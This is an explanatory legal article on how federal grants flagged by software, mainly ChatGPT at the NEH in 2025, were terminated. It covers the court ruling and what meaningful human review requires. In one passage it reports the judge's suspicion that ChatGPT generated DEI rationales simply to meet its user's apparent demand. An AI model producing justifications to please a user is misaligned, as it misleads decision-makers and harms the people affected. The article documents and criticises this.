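# Human Review When Software Flags a Public Grant for Termination: What Due Process and Administrative Law Require

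## What does it mean for software to flag a grant, and which laws apply?

A federal grant is money that a US government agency gives to a person or organisation to carry out a public purpose. It differs from a procurement contract, under which the government buys goods or services for its own use, as the law professor Ann Woolhandler explains in *Contracts, Grants, and the Limits of Executive Discretion* (2026). Research and humanities grants are usually discretionary, meaning that Congress creates and funds a programme and the agency chooses among applicants on merit.

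Terminating a grant means ending an award before its period is over, so that the recipient does not get the rest of the money. The second Trump administration has terminated awards worth billions of dollars, often because they did not fit its policies, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) in *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Officials used software to find many of these awards. The software flagged, or marked, an award if it met some test, such as relating to a disfavoured subject. The legal question is what has to happen between the flag and the termination.

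### The life of an award

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds scholarship and public humanities work, awarded William Goldstein, a writer and editor, $60,000 to write a biography of Larry Kramer, the playwright and AIDS activist. Judge McMahon describes the award in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the May 2026 ruling on the NEH terminations.

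An application to NEH goes first to a peer-review panel and then to staff, who make a recommendation. It then goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the agency's Chairperson and twenty-six private citizens with a record in the field. The Chairperson makes the final decision and, with narrow exceptions, may not approve or reject an application before receiving the Council's recommendation. Adam Wolfson, the acting chairman, testified that chairs accept that recommendation more than 90 percent of the time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest source of US grants for biomedical research, had a similar process when the administration took office. Woolhandler describes a published funding notice, scoring by a group made up mostly of outside scientists, review by an advisory committee and a final choice by the head of the institute, who is a political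 appointee. Both systems leave room for political judgment, but only after experts have read the application.

If the agency approves an application, it issues an award document. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2026) defines "Federal award" as either the money or the document that sets its terms. Those terms fix the period of the work and can restrict the recipient's other employment, so a grantee may stand to lose more than the unpaid balance if the award is terminated. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, alleges that NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian, alleges that his award barred him from teaching.

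Agencies seldom pay out a whole grant at the start. For recipients other than states, the eCFR's *Post Federal Award Requirements* (2026) limits advances to the minimum the recipient needs and ties them to immediate cash requirements. Otherwise, the agency reimburses the recipient, normally within 30 days of a request. While the award runs, the agency may not withhold payment for allowable costs unless a statute or regulation requires it, the recipient has broken the award's terms, or the recipient owes the government an overdue debt. Longer awards may also run in successive budget periods, each with its own funding. Almost any active grant therefore has money still to come. Goldstein had received $50,000 and expected the last $10,000 in July 2025, but never received it because the grant was terminated on 3 April 2025.

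An award normally ends with closeout, when the agency confirms that the recipient has finished the required work and paperwork. The eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination* (2026) provides four ways for it to end sooner. The agency may terminate the award if the recipient fails to comply with its terms, the two sides may agree to end it, or the recipient may withdraw by written notice. The agency may also use a termination clause in the award. Such a clause may cover, "to the extent authorized by law", awards that no longer serve the programme's goals or the agency's priorities. The agency must state every termination clause clearly in the award.

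Agencies relied heavily in 2025 on the wording about priorities, which is fairly new. Woolhandler notes that until 2020 the general federal rules allowed an agency to terminate a grant only for non-compliance or for cause. Wolfson, after roughly two decades at NEH, could think of only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had not complied.

### What a flag is

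A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. The types relevant to grants are keyword lists, trained classifiers and prompted language models. Any of them may work from far less text than the expert reviewers had. At NEH, the text was a short project description in a spreadsheet.

The simplest method is a keyword search, in which the program returns every award whose description contains a word on a list. Justin Fox worked at NEH for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump created by executive order in January 2025 to cut federal spending. Fox kept a list headed "Detection Codes", which included "Tribal", "Equality", "Melting Pot" and "Gay". The acting director of the National Science Foundation likewise described using "keyword searches and analytics" on that agency's grants. Anyone can see why a keyword search flagged an award, because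 the matching word is in the description. But the search ignores what the word means, so a search for "equity" would flag a study of private equity firms and miss a project on racial fairness whose description used other words.

A trained classifier replaces the list with a statistical rule. People first label a set of examples, such as grants that staff have rated "low", "medium" or "high" for some subject. A training program then adjusts the rule until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier gives each new description a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which an award is flagged. The share of flags that are wrong depends on that cutoff and on how rare the awards are that the agency is looking for. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 awards meet the test, and that the classifier flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It sorts 900 awards correctly, but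 it flags 45 awards rightly and 95 wrongly, so about two in three flags are mistakes.

A language model such as ChatGPT does not need a word list or new labelled examples. The user writes an instruction, called a prompt, in ordinary English and adds the project description, and the model generates a reply. Fox's prompt asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion, the label officials used to select many of the cancelled grants) and called for a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, so the meaning of the test depended on the model's training, and neither he nor a grantee could look it up. Such a reply resembles a decision more than a score does, because it includes a reason. But the model generates the reason too, and a reader cannot tell whether it describes the project fairly without checking the project's own papers.

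A flag from any tool shows only that a text met that tool's criteria. An official who wants to end the award must still establish that the project is what the flag suggests, that this conflicts with the agency's goals or priorities, and that both the award's terms and the programme's statute permit termination for such a conflict. Software working from a one-paragraph description can provide some evidence on the first point and none on the others. Early in 2025, NEH's own staff rated grants for their connection to DEI and related subjects, and McMahon records that those ratings did not themselves end any grant.

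### Who decides, the person or the software

In a fully automated arrangement, once the program flags an award, the system sends the termination letter and stops the payments without human involvement. The NIH and NEH terminations of 2025 were not fully automated, since people compiled the lists and sent the letters.

More commonly, software recommends and a person decides. That person may read the application, check the award's terms and reject half the flags, or may approve the whole list unread. Woolhandler reports evidence in the NIH litigation that a senior official approved a termination list two minutes after receiving it from a DOGE employee. Meaningful human review means review by a person who has the authority, information, time and competence to reject the software's output, and who uses them.

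An official can also decide first to end an award, or a whole class of awards, and then have software supply the reasons. Language models are well suited to this because they can generate a justification on request. McMahon suspected something close to this at NEH, where Fox ran ChatGPT on grants that the staff had rated as unconnected to DEI. She thought it would hardly be surprising if the model had produced rationales simply to meet its user's apparent demand. In such a case, a person made the decision, which satisfies a bare requirement of human involvement, but the stated reason did not lead to that decision. A single episode can also mix the arrangements, with a keyword search picking some awards and a language model writing explanations for others.

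### Four sources of law

Among the rules that govern a federal grant, CRS ranks the statute that creates the programme first, federal regulations second, and agency guidance and the terms of the award third. The Constitution takes precedence over all of them, and a general statute on administrative procedure also applies.

**The programme's statute** determines who may act and for what purposes. For NEH, this is the National Foundation on the Arts and the Humanities Act of 1965, which empowers the Chairperson to make grants with the Council's advice. One of the Act's listed purposes is to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", so a search for "diversity" can flag a project that serves a purpose Congress set. The Act also provides consequences for a recipient who substantially fails to fulfil an award's purposes. McMahon found nothing in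 it that authorises wholesale revocation of grants because a new administration disagrees with the previous one. Ultra vires is the legal term for an action that exceeds the legal powers of the person or body that took it.

**The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA)** is the main US statute on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It allows a court to set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", roughly one without a rational explanation. The NEH grantees made that argument, but McMahon instead ruled for them based on the First Amendment, equal protection and DOGE's lack of statutory authority. Which court should hear such claims is also unsettled. In the NIH case, a majority of the Supreme Court indicated in 2025 that challenges to grant terminations should probably go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims for money against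 the government. Woolhandler criticises that result and argues that judges should apply APA standards whichever court hears the case.

**The Uniform Guidance**, in Title 2, Part 200 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the grounds on which an agency may end an award and the steps it must follow. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, first issued it in 2013. It calls itself guidance, but at least 35 departments and agencies have adopted it in their own regulations. It may soon change. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), proposed on 29 May, would let an agency terminate an award whenever it determines that doing so is in its own interest, according to the Congressional Research Service. OMB planned to finish the rule by 1 October, but Congress has blocked it for now. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the *Continuing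 Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) forbids issuing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap spending act, the American Public Power Association reported. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an 18 November appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, gives the same expiry date. The existing termination rule therefore still applies in early December 2026.

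**The Constitution** can limit the government's reasons for ending an award and can require it to hear the grantee first. The First Amendment limits decisions that penalise a viewpoint, and equal protection limits those based on characteristics such as race or sex. Procedural due process is the right to fair procedure before the government takes life, liberty or property. The Supreme Court applied it to welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), but a grantee can invoke it only by showing a property interest, meaning a legitimate claim of entitlement to the money.

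No general US statute gives grantees a right to human review of a decision that software made or shaped. The authorities that CRS listed in June 2026 include no such law, although Congress could write one into a particular programme. A grantee who argues that a person had to examine the flag must derive that duty from one of the four sources, and what the grantee has to prove depends on which one. If the statute reserves the decision to a named official, the grantee can object that someone else made it, even if the flag was accurate. An argument under the APA depends on what the agency considered and how it explained its decision, so an official's signature is not enough to defeat it.

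## How was ChatGPT used to end humanities grants?

DOGE officials working at NEH used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the agency's staff had rated as unconnected to it. They copied its answers into spreadsheets and built termination lists from them. By 3 April 2025, about three weeks after their first meeting at the agency, they had ended more than 1,400 awards worth over $100 million. About 400 of those were grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. Most of the detail comes from testimony and documents the grantees obtained in their lawsuit, because the record the government first gave the court did not mention ChatGPT.

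### Staff ratings and keyword searches

The review began with two executive orders that President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. One directed agencies to end grants for DEI and "environmental justice" as far as the law allowed, and to identify who had received such funding since January 2021. The other directed them to stop funding "gender ideology". In response, Brett Bobley, NEH's chief information officer, had staff rate each award made since the start of the Biden administration as high, medium, low or not applicable (N/A) for those subjects.

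*Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), from the lead plaintiff, the American Council of Learned Societies, gives some of the staff's reasons for their ratings. Staff rated a book on Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high", partly because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land. They rated Nicole Jenkins's study of Black women's experiences "medium". The ratings concerned a project's subject, not whether the grantee had kept to the award's terms.

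Fox had started separately, before he and Nate Cavanaugh, who led DOGE's team for small agencies, met NEH's leaders on 12 March. He ran his "Detection Codes" through the public descriptions of the agency's grants and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels that he later admitted were subjective. His spreadsheet, *Craziest Grants* (2026), which the plaintiffs filed in court, includes a season of the public television series *Poetry in America*. McMahon picked out a virtual-reality project about Mesa Verde National Park and a book on HIV/AIDS activism in prisons. The keyword list had no terms for majority groups, such as "white" or "heterosexual". Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had worked in government or judged humanities projects before.

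On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, a spreadsheet of 1,295 awards from the Biden years. About $322 million remained, which Cavanaugh said could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be a "clean slate". So DOGE was already looking at Biden-era awards as a group before Fox submitted the N/A grants to ChatGPT.

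### The question to ChatGPT

Adam Wolfson, then NEH's assistant chair for programmes, sent the staff ratings to the DOGE team the next day. Fox gave ChatGPT the description of each of the 1,162 grants that staff had marked N/A, using the same prompt each time. The question was, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to be factual, run to fewer than 120 characters, and begin with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The last instruction banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

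By 19 March, Fox had sent McDonald and Wolfson an email headed *NEH Grants* (2025) with a spreadsheet of grants that staff had marked N/A but "which we flagged for DEI involvement". The work had apparently taken less than a week.

The prompt made a yes likely because its test was whether a grant "relate[d] at all" to DEI, and almost any project in history or literature concerns some group of people or hopes to reach a wider audience. The 120-character limit allowed roughly twenty words, too few to weigh a passing reference against a project's purpose. Fox testified that he wanted "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he was in effect asking only for reasons that it did.

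ChatGPT also had only the short description in the spreadsheet to work from. Fox left his broad definition of DEI out of the prompt. He testified that he counted any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion as DEI.

### Two misfires

One of the projects that ChatGPT classified as DEI was "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry changed American cities between 1950 and 1980. According to its description, people from the industry went to cities across the country to persuade or force officials to rewrite building codes, infrastructure codes and waste programmes to favour plastics. This study of lobbying and municipal regulation drew on evidence from cities including New York, Los Angeles, Cleveland and Pittsburgh. ChatGPT's explanation, which ended with the tag "#DEI", was that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics,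 which affected waste management and infrastructure codes.

The reply is a fair summary of the project, but apart from the tag, nothing in it relates to DEI, even on Fox's broad definition. It also broke two of the prompt's rules by exceeding 170 characters and using the banned phrase "this description". Anyone who read the reply with a little care would have had reason to doubt it without opening the application.

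The other project set out to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses that are not part of the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees and the Testament of Moses, which survive in fragments. The highly technical work involved photographing pages in many wavelengths of light to bring out faded ink, a method called multispectral imaging, and then reconstructing the text. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI in a single sentence about the insight the project could offer into "Jewish thought from two thousand years ago".

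This mistake is harder to catch than the one about plastics, because a reviewer would first have to decide what DEI meant. The explanation is accurate, and the answer may have been right by Fox's standard, since he counted anything about a particular religion or culture as DEI. But under the dictionary definitions that McMahon quotes, DEI is about equal and inclusive treatment, especially for people who have faced exclusion, and reconstructing an ancient text is not an example of it.

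Other answers seem to have depended on a word or two. The Whaling Museum & Education Center had described its planned displays around a full-size whale skeleton as "inclusive", among other things, and ChatGPT's explanation repeated the word. Its explanation for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. Museums and archives routinely describe their work in such terms, so a test that reacts to them will flag much ordinary preservation and teaching. Fortune (2026) also counted 11 grants for heating and air-conditioning equipment among those that ChatGPT analysed.

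### From the answers to the letters

Fox then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. He marked a grant as DEI if staff had flagged it, even if they had rated it only "low" rather than "high". In the combined spreadsheet, 1,057 grants had a yes in the column headed "Yes/No DEI?", and another column was headed "DEI Rationale". If the flag came from staff, the rationale read "NEH identified DEI involvement", as it does for an award to Say Burgin in the plaintiffs' list *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026). Otherwise, Fox pasted in ChatGPT's explanation word for word.

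Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the explanations. He later testified that he did not think AI was a suitable way to choose grants for termination, and he disagreed with several of the explanations that lawyers showed him at his deposition. One was for a project to digitise flap books from a medical history collection at the University of Minnesota so that readers could work the flaps on a screen. The rationale in the spreadsheet was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said "mischaracterizes the grant". On 1 April 2025, he had asked DOGE to spare grants whose rationales showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

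The two men had by then moved on to the 400 or so Biden-era grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They treated these as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. One funded teaching about the Holocaust at Seton Hall University, and McDonald thought it neither DEI nor wasteful. *NEH Grants* (2026), DOGE's list of awards to organisations that it wanted to cancel, includes a University of Michigan excavation at Jebel Barkal, an ancient Kushite city in Sudan. None of that $149,782 award had been paid.

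NEH's leaders could suggest grants to spare, but Cavanaugh confirmed that nothing related to DEI could go on the "keep" list. They had no way to correct a wrong flag. About 40 awards survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. Another spreadsheet, also headed *NEH Grants* (2026), lists 29 awards to keep, including the papers of the social reformer Jane Addams.

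The termination letters went out under McDonald's name between 1 and 3 April. Fox drafted them with a DOGE lawyer, typed in the signature himself and sent them from an account outside NEH's official email. On 3 April he told McDonald that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had reached their recipients.

### What the figures count

Press accounts have confused several of these numbers. Granted AI, a software vendor, reported that NEH lost 97% of its active grants, and the court's figures support that. DOGE's "to cancel" lists held about 1,477 grants and about 40 survived, so the lists covered 97% of roughly 1,517 grants. The figure does not measure how often ChatGPT answered yes.

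Fortune reported that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants (91%). But the American Council of Learned Societies says the 1,057 include the grants that NEH staff had flagged. TribLive reported that the DOGE team used ChatGPT instead of the staff's ratings, but McMahon found that the team combined the two.

ChatGPT's share of the flagged grants can only be estimated. If the pool was 1,517 awards and staff marked 1,162 N/A, then staff flagged about 355. That leaves about 700 flagged by ChatGPT, or 60% of the grants Fox submitted to it. This estimate assumes that all the lists cover the same awards, but they may not, because Cavanaugh's first list had only 1,295.

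The same figures suggest that a flag made little difference to whether a grant survived. DOGE ended the 1,057 grants marked as DEI, but it also put about 420 of the 460 or so others on the lists, so it ended about nine in ten unflagged grants too. McMahon found that the DEI label was the only basis for ending the 1,057, but DOGE would probably have ended many of them anyway as Biden-era awards. A careful check of ChatGPT's answers might have removed the false explanations without saving the grants.

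There is no sign that anyone made such a check. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at the description, the size of the grant and the money left, and did not open the applications or visit project websites. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government identified any grant he had kept because he disagreed with a "yes" from ChatGPT. McMahon found no evidence that anyone had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense.

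### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026 on three grounds:

- **First Amendment:** DOGE chose grants for the views it thought they expressed and for their association with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection:** DOGE used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria for ending grants.
- **Lack of authority:** Congress had given DOGE no power to end NEH grants, so the terminations were ultra vires.

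McMahon did not decide the APA claims, including the argument that ending grants en masse without considering them individually was arbitrary and capricious. The plaintiffs had not sought summary judgment under the APA, and winning on those claims would have brought them no additional relief. She also preferred to wait for the Supreme Court, whose recent orders had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear such claims.

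Some announcements of the ruling obscure this. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, said that McMahon had granted their motion "on all counts". This is true of the motion, but the lawsuit also contained the APA claims. McMahon criticized the lack of review in her First Amendment reasoning, where she rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT for the classifications. She did not hold that administrative law requires a person to check a chatbot's answers.

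### Other agencies

There is less evidence about human checking at other agencies. The National Science Foundation used keyword searches to find awards to examine, but this does not establish whether programme officers then read the proposals or how many matches they rejected.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE used a language model on contracts, not grants. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, had written a program to find contracts the department could do without and label them "munchable". The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and labelled more than 2,000 contracts munchable. It also made basic errors, such as valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000.

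ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. The department said its staff had reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any, and Lavingia said he would never recommend acting on the program's output alone. If the department's account is right, its contractors got a review that NEH's grantees did not. But the account does not show what the reviewers read or how many of the program's labels they overturned.

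## Who must make the decision, and when does human review count?

Only the official whom Congress put in charge of the programme, or someone lawfully acting for that official, may decide to end a grant. Staff, outside advisers and software may help, but the official must be free to reject their recommendations. Judge McMahon ruled against the NEH terminations partly because McDonald, the acting chairman, lacked that freedom. Her ruling is less useful to a grantee when the right official approves a list of flagged grants, however quickly. The law on that situation comes mostly from older cases, which favour the government more than a grantee might expect.

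### Staff, outsiders and tools

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. When Congress gives a power to a named official, courts generally presume that the official may delegate it to subordinates, unless the statute indicates otherwise. They presume that the official may not delegate it to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide which parts of the telephone network competitors could use. The federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may ask outsiders for facts and advice but must make the final decision itself, and may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision. One reason is that outsiders, unlike subordinates, do not answer to the official.

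Congress can set tighter limits, as it did in the NEH statute. The National Council on the Humanities may let the Chairperson act on small applications without its recommendation, but only up to $30,000 each and 10% of the year's appropriation in total, and the Council must review those actions. These limits apply to awards. McMahon did not read the statute as requiring the Chairperson to consult the Council before every step against an existing grant, so a Chairperson with a lawful ground could presumably terminate one without consulting the Council.

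Fox and Cavanaugh worked for the federal government but were not McDonald's employees. Their formal employer was the General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing, and Cavanaugh described Steve Davis, a senior DOGE official, as "effectively" his manager. That puts them closer to outside advisers than to NEH staff. The government argued that McDonald had made the decision himself, and McMahon did not rule on whether McDonald could have formally delegated it to them.

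A program cannot hold an office or answer for a decision, so the legal question is which person adopted its output. McMahon took this approach when she called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". Her ruling on authority depends on whether DOGE or McDonald chose which grants to terminate. DOGE would still have lacked authority if Fox had read all 1,162 descriptions himself, but the grantees would not have won on this ground if McDonald had written the prompt and freely chosen the grants.

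### The three-part test

People who challenge an agency's decision usually sue under the APA. Ultra vires review is an older remedy, which lets a judge stop officials who act without legal power even if no statute expressly allows the lawsuit. The Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that it is strictly limited, because plaintiffs could otherwise use it to get around the limits Congress has placed on ordinary review. McMahon required the grantees to show three things:

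1. No statute expressly rules out all judicial review.
2. They have no other adequate way to get the claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

The first was easy because nothing in the NEH statute bars review. On the second, McMahon found that the Court of Federal Claims could not grant the grantees' request to undo the terminations. The APA was an uncertain alternative because it covers only an "agency", and DOGE is part of the Executive Office of the President. In a public records case, the government had argued that DOGE was not an agency because it only gave advice. McMahon would not let the government take that position and then offer the APA as the grantees' remedy.

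On the third, McMahon found that DOGE had no power over NEH grants. Congress did not create DOGE, and the only statute cited in its founding order, on temporary organisations, covers matters such as staffing and pay. The President could not grant that power by executive order either. Here she relied on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In any case, Trump's orders left the decisions to agency heads and told DOGE teams to "advise" them.

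This third part looks the most open to challenge on appeal. The test requires a specific prohibition, and McMahon did not identify a provision that expressly reserves terminations to the Chairperson. She acknowledged that the statute's rules on the Chairperson and the Council concern awards. If a recipient substantially fails to fulfil a grant's purposes, the statute lets the Chairperson count the failure against future applications, forbid use of NEH's name, or require a disclaimer, but it does not list termination. McMahon answered that the case involved "something more basic" than a misread statute, because Congress had given DOGE no authority that it could have misread. That reasoning is persuasive for a body that Congress never created, but an appeals court could apply the Supreme Court's wording more strictly.

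### Why McDonald's signature did not count

The argument about DOGE's powers mattered only if DOGE had made the decision. McDonald's name was on the letters, so McMahon had to determine who had actually decided.

In an email on 31 March 2025, Fox told McDonald that they needed a plan for the final terminations by the next morning and that "we" would carry it out that week. He wrote that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked McDonald to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that this was a "time pressure tactic". McMahon took the email to mean that the terminations would go ahead with or without McDonald.

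McDonald replied the next day with an unsuccessful request to spare some grants. He also wrote, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Wolfson conceded at his deposition that this sentence was "hard to reconcile" with the claim that McDonald had the final say.

McDonald could not explain the results either. NEH kept a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to *Encyclopedia Virginia*, and he had no idea why. He gave a similar answer about a project on the records of the Council of Jewish Federations. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote many of the explanations, so he also had no reason to treat them with extra caution. McMahon thought that someone who could not explain why some grants survived and others did not was plainly not exercising "meaningful decisionmaking authority".

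Other NEH officials described events the same way at the time. Bobley, the chief information officer, wrote to a grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening". Christopher Thornton, who directed the research division, wrote that ending some fellowships "was not an agency decision".

McMahon concluded that McDonald's only decision was to let DOGE put his name on the letters, and she called his signature a "fig leaf". An official may have an assistant sign for him, so the signature was not invalid merely because Fox typed it. It failed because McDonald had not himself decided to terminate the grants.

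### The government's account, and the reach of the ruling

The government maintained throughout that McDonald was the final decision-maker, and he testified that he "was the final decider". This position has some support. He allowed the letters to go out in his name. About 40 grants survived, and ACLS (2026), the council's public list of court exhibits, attributes a spreadsheet of "grants to keep" to McDonald and Wolfson, so some of their suggestions may have succeeded. An agency head who accepts a recommendation he dislikes because the President's advisers favour it has still made the decision.

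But McDonald's influence was narrow. The American Council of Learned Societies says that he and Wolfson could propose sparing only grants about the American Revolution or those whose loss "would not reflect well" on the administration. McMahon found it decisive that DOGE had overruled McDonald, which an adviser cannot do.

McMahon reached this conclusion at summary judgment, where a judge can rule without a trial only if the parties have no genuine dispute over the facts that matter. McDonald's testimony would normally create such a dispute, but she relied on a precedent that lets a judge disregard self-serving testimony when the rest of the evidence thoroughly contradicts it. The government could argue on appeal that McDonald's testimony at least warranted a trial.

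The grantees would probably have lost their claim about authority without the emails and depositions. In July 2025, before they had that evidence, McMahon thought the claim was unlikely to succeed. Her preliminary opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) already described the notices as "purportedly signed" by McDonald and sent at the behest of DOGE representatives. Those facts were suspicious, but they did not show who had chosen which grants to terminate.

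The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, reported that the ruling covers about 1,400 grantees because McMahon certified a class action. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeals court could uphold the result on constitutional grounds without deciding who had authority. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, presents the appeal as a question of equal protection on its case page, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

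The facts were also extreme, since few agency heads put in writing that a decision belongs to somebody else. And the court's declaration is broader than its reasoning. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments* quotes the declaration that DOGE officials had no authority to "identify, select, or direct" terminations. McMahon objected that DOGE had gone beyond advice, so the ruling probably does not stop an agency head from asking outsiders for a list of candidates and then making a real choice, even though "identify," read alone, might forbid outsiders from drawing up that list.

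### How much must the right official consider?

If the official named by Congress makes the choice, the next issue is how much of the material that official must look at. The main authorities are two Supreme Court decisions from a long dispute over livestock dealers' fees at the Kansas City stockyards.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), dealers alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum fees without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The Court held that, if this was true, the order was invalid. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary had to consider the evidence before deciding. Examiners could still take the evidence, and staff could sift and analyse it.

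The dispute returned to the Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), after the dealers' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and what he discussed with his staff. The Court held that he should never have had to answer, comparing him to a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a judgment. So an official may have a duty to consider the evidence, but challengers can rarely question him about whether he did.

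The 1936 rule probably does not apply to most grant terminations. The statute in that case required a "full hearing", and the Court based its reasoning on that requirement. Ending a grant is usually an informal decision, meaning that no statute requires a trial-like hearing. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to impose extra procedures on informal decisions when neither the APA nor another law required them.

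A grantee can answer that the principle applies beyond hearings, since an official cannot exercise judgment over something he has not considered. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) gives that argument some support. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a road through a Memphis park without making formal findings, and the Supreme Court told the lower court to examine whether he had considered the relevant factors. But an official can meet that duty partly through staff work, and the cases do not establish that the person who ends a grant must personally read its file.

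The standard is modest even when an official does have to consider a large record. In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974), a new head of the Food and Drug Administration signed complex rules on vitamins and dietary supplements about two weeks after taking office. The challengers wanted to question him, arguing that he could hardly have read everything. The Second Circuit refused to allow it. The court thought it was enough for him to consider summaries of the objections and the agency's answers and to confer with his staff. Federal judges in New York, including McMahon, must follow the Second Circuit's precedents.

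### The presumption of regularity

Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. They therefore normally accept a letter with the right signature as proof that the right person made the decision. A grantee who disputes this has to produce the evidence, often before seeing the agency's files.

Haste alone seldom proves that an official's review was inadequate. In *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996), the Federal Election Commission had lost an earlier case because its membership was unconstitutional. It removed the improper members and voted again to approve its pending lawsuits. The appeals court in Washington accepted the new vote, even though it might have been a rubber stamp, and declined to examine how carefully the commissioners had deliberated. The same reluctance could protect an official who approves a termination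 list within minutes, as a senior official apparently did at NIH. The government could say that the official had studied the awards earlier.

Under *Overton Park*, if an agency recorded its findings when it decided, challengers need a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before they can question the decision-makers. If it made no such findings, questioning those officials may be the only way to review the decision effectively. An agency that writes down its reasons at the time therefore protects its officials from depositions, quite apart from its duty to explain itself.

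At NEH, the record the government first produced did not explain how the grants were chosen. In December 2025, McMahon found it incomplete and ordered the government to hand over DOGE's material, including the shared spreadsheet central to the review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she then overruled the government's objections to depositions of NEH officials and DOGE staff. Her later reasoning on authority does not mention the Morgan cases or the presumption of regularity, but emails from the time that contradict the official account are the sort of evidence that overcomes the presumption.

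### A working test of meaningful review

No court has set a general test for when a person's review of a software flag counts. The five elements below are an inference from the NEH ruling and the older cases. The first four describe what the reviewer needs, and the fifth covers how others can tell that the review was real.

| Element | What it means | What happened at NEH |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can reject a flag, and the rejection stands | DOGE overruled McDonald's objections |
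| Information | The reviewer knows where the flag came from and sees material that could contradict it | McDonald did not know about ChatGPT, and Fox and Cavanaugh did not open the applications |
| Time | The reviewer can check the facts on which the decision depends | Fox demanded a final plan by the next morning |
| Competence | The reviewer understands the subject, the programme's legal purposes and the tool's limits | Fox and Cavanaugh had no experience of judging humanities projects, and Fox did not know how ChatGPT understood DEI |
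| Evidence of disagreement | Records show that reviewers rejected some flags, or why they rejected none | Nobody identified a ChatGPT "yes" that Fox had rejected |

The legal support for requiring a reviewer to have authority, information, time and competence is uneven. Authority has the firmest basis, because an official who cannot reject a termination has not made the decision. Information has some support in *Overton Park* and, where a statute requires a hearing, in the 1936 *Morgan* decision. Time and competence have weaker support because courts usually presume both. A lack of either matters mainly as evidence that the reviewer did not consider something important, and experiments on how often people catch a program's mistakes may help to prove that failure. Some foreign data-protection rules use similar criteria for human involvement.

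The last element comes from McMahon's First Amendment reasoning, where she relied on the fact that Fox had not rejected any ChatGPT "yes." She was discussing DOGE's own checking, not the chairman's, and she did not announce a rule that reviewers must reject some share of flags. A reviewer might approve every flag because every flag is right, but that is unlikely on a long list. If each flag independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 400 flags on a list are right is less than 2%.

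### Four hundred summaries in an afternoon

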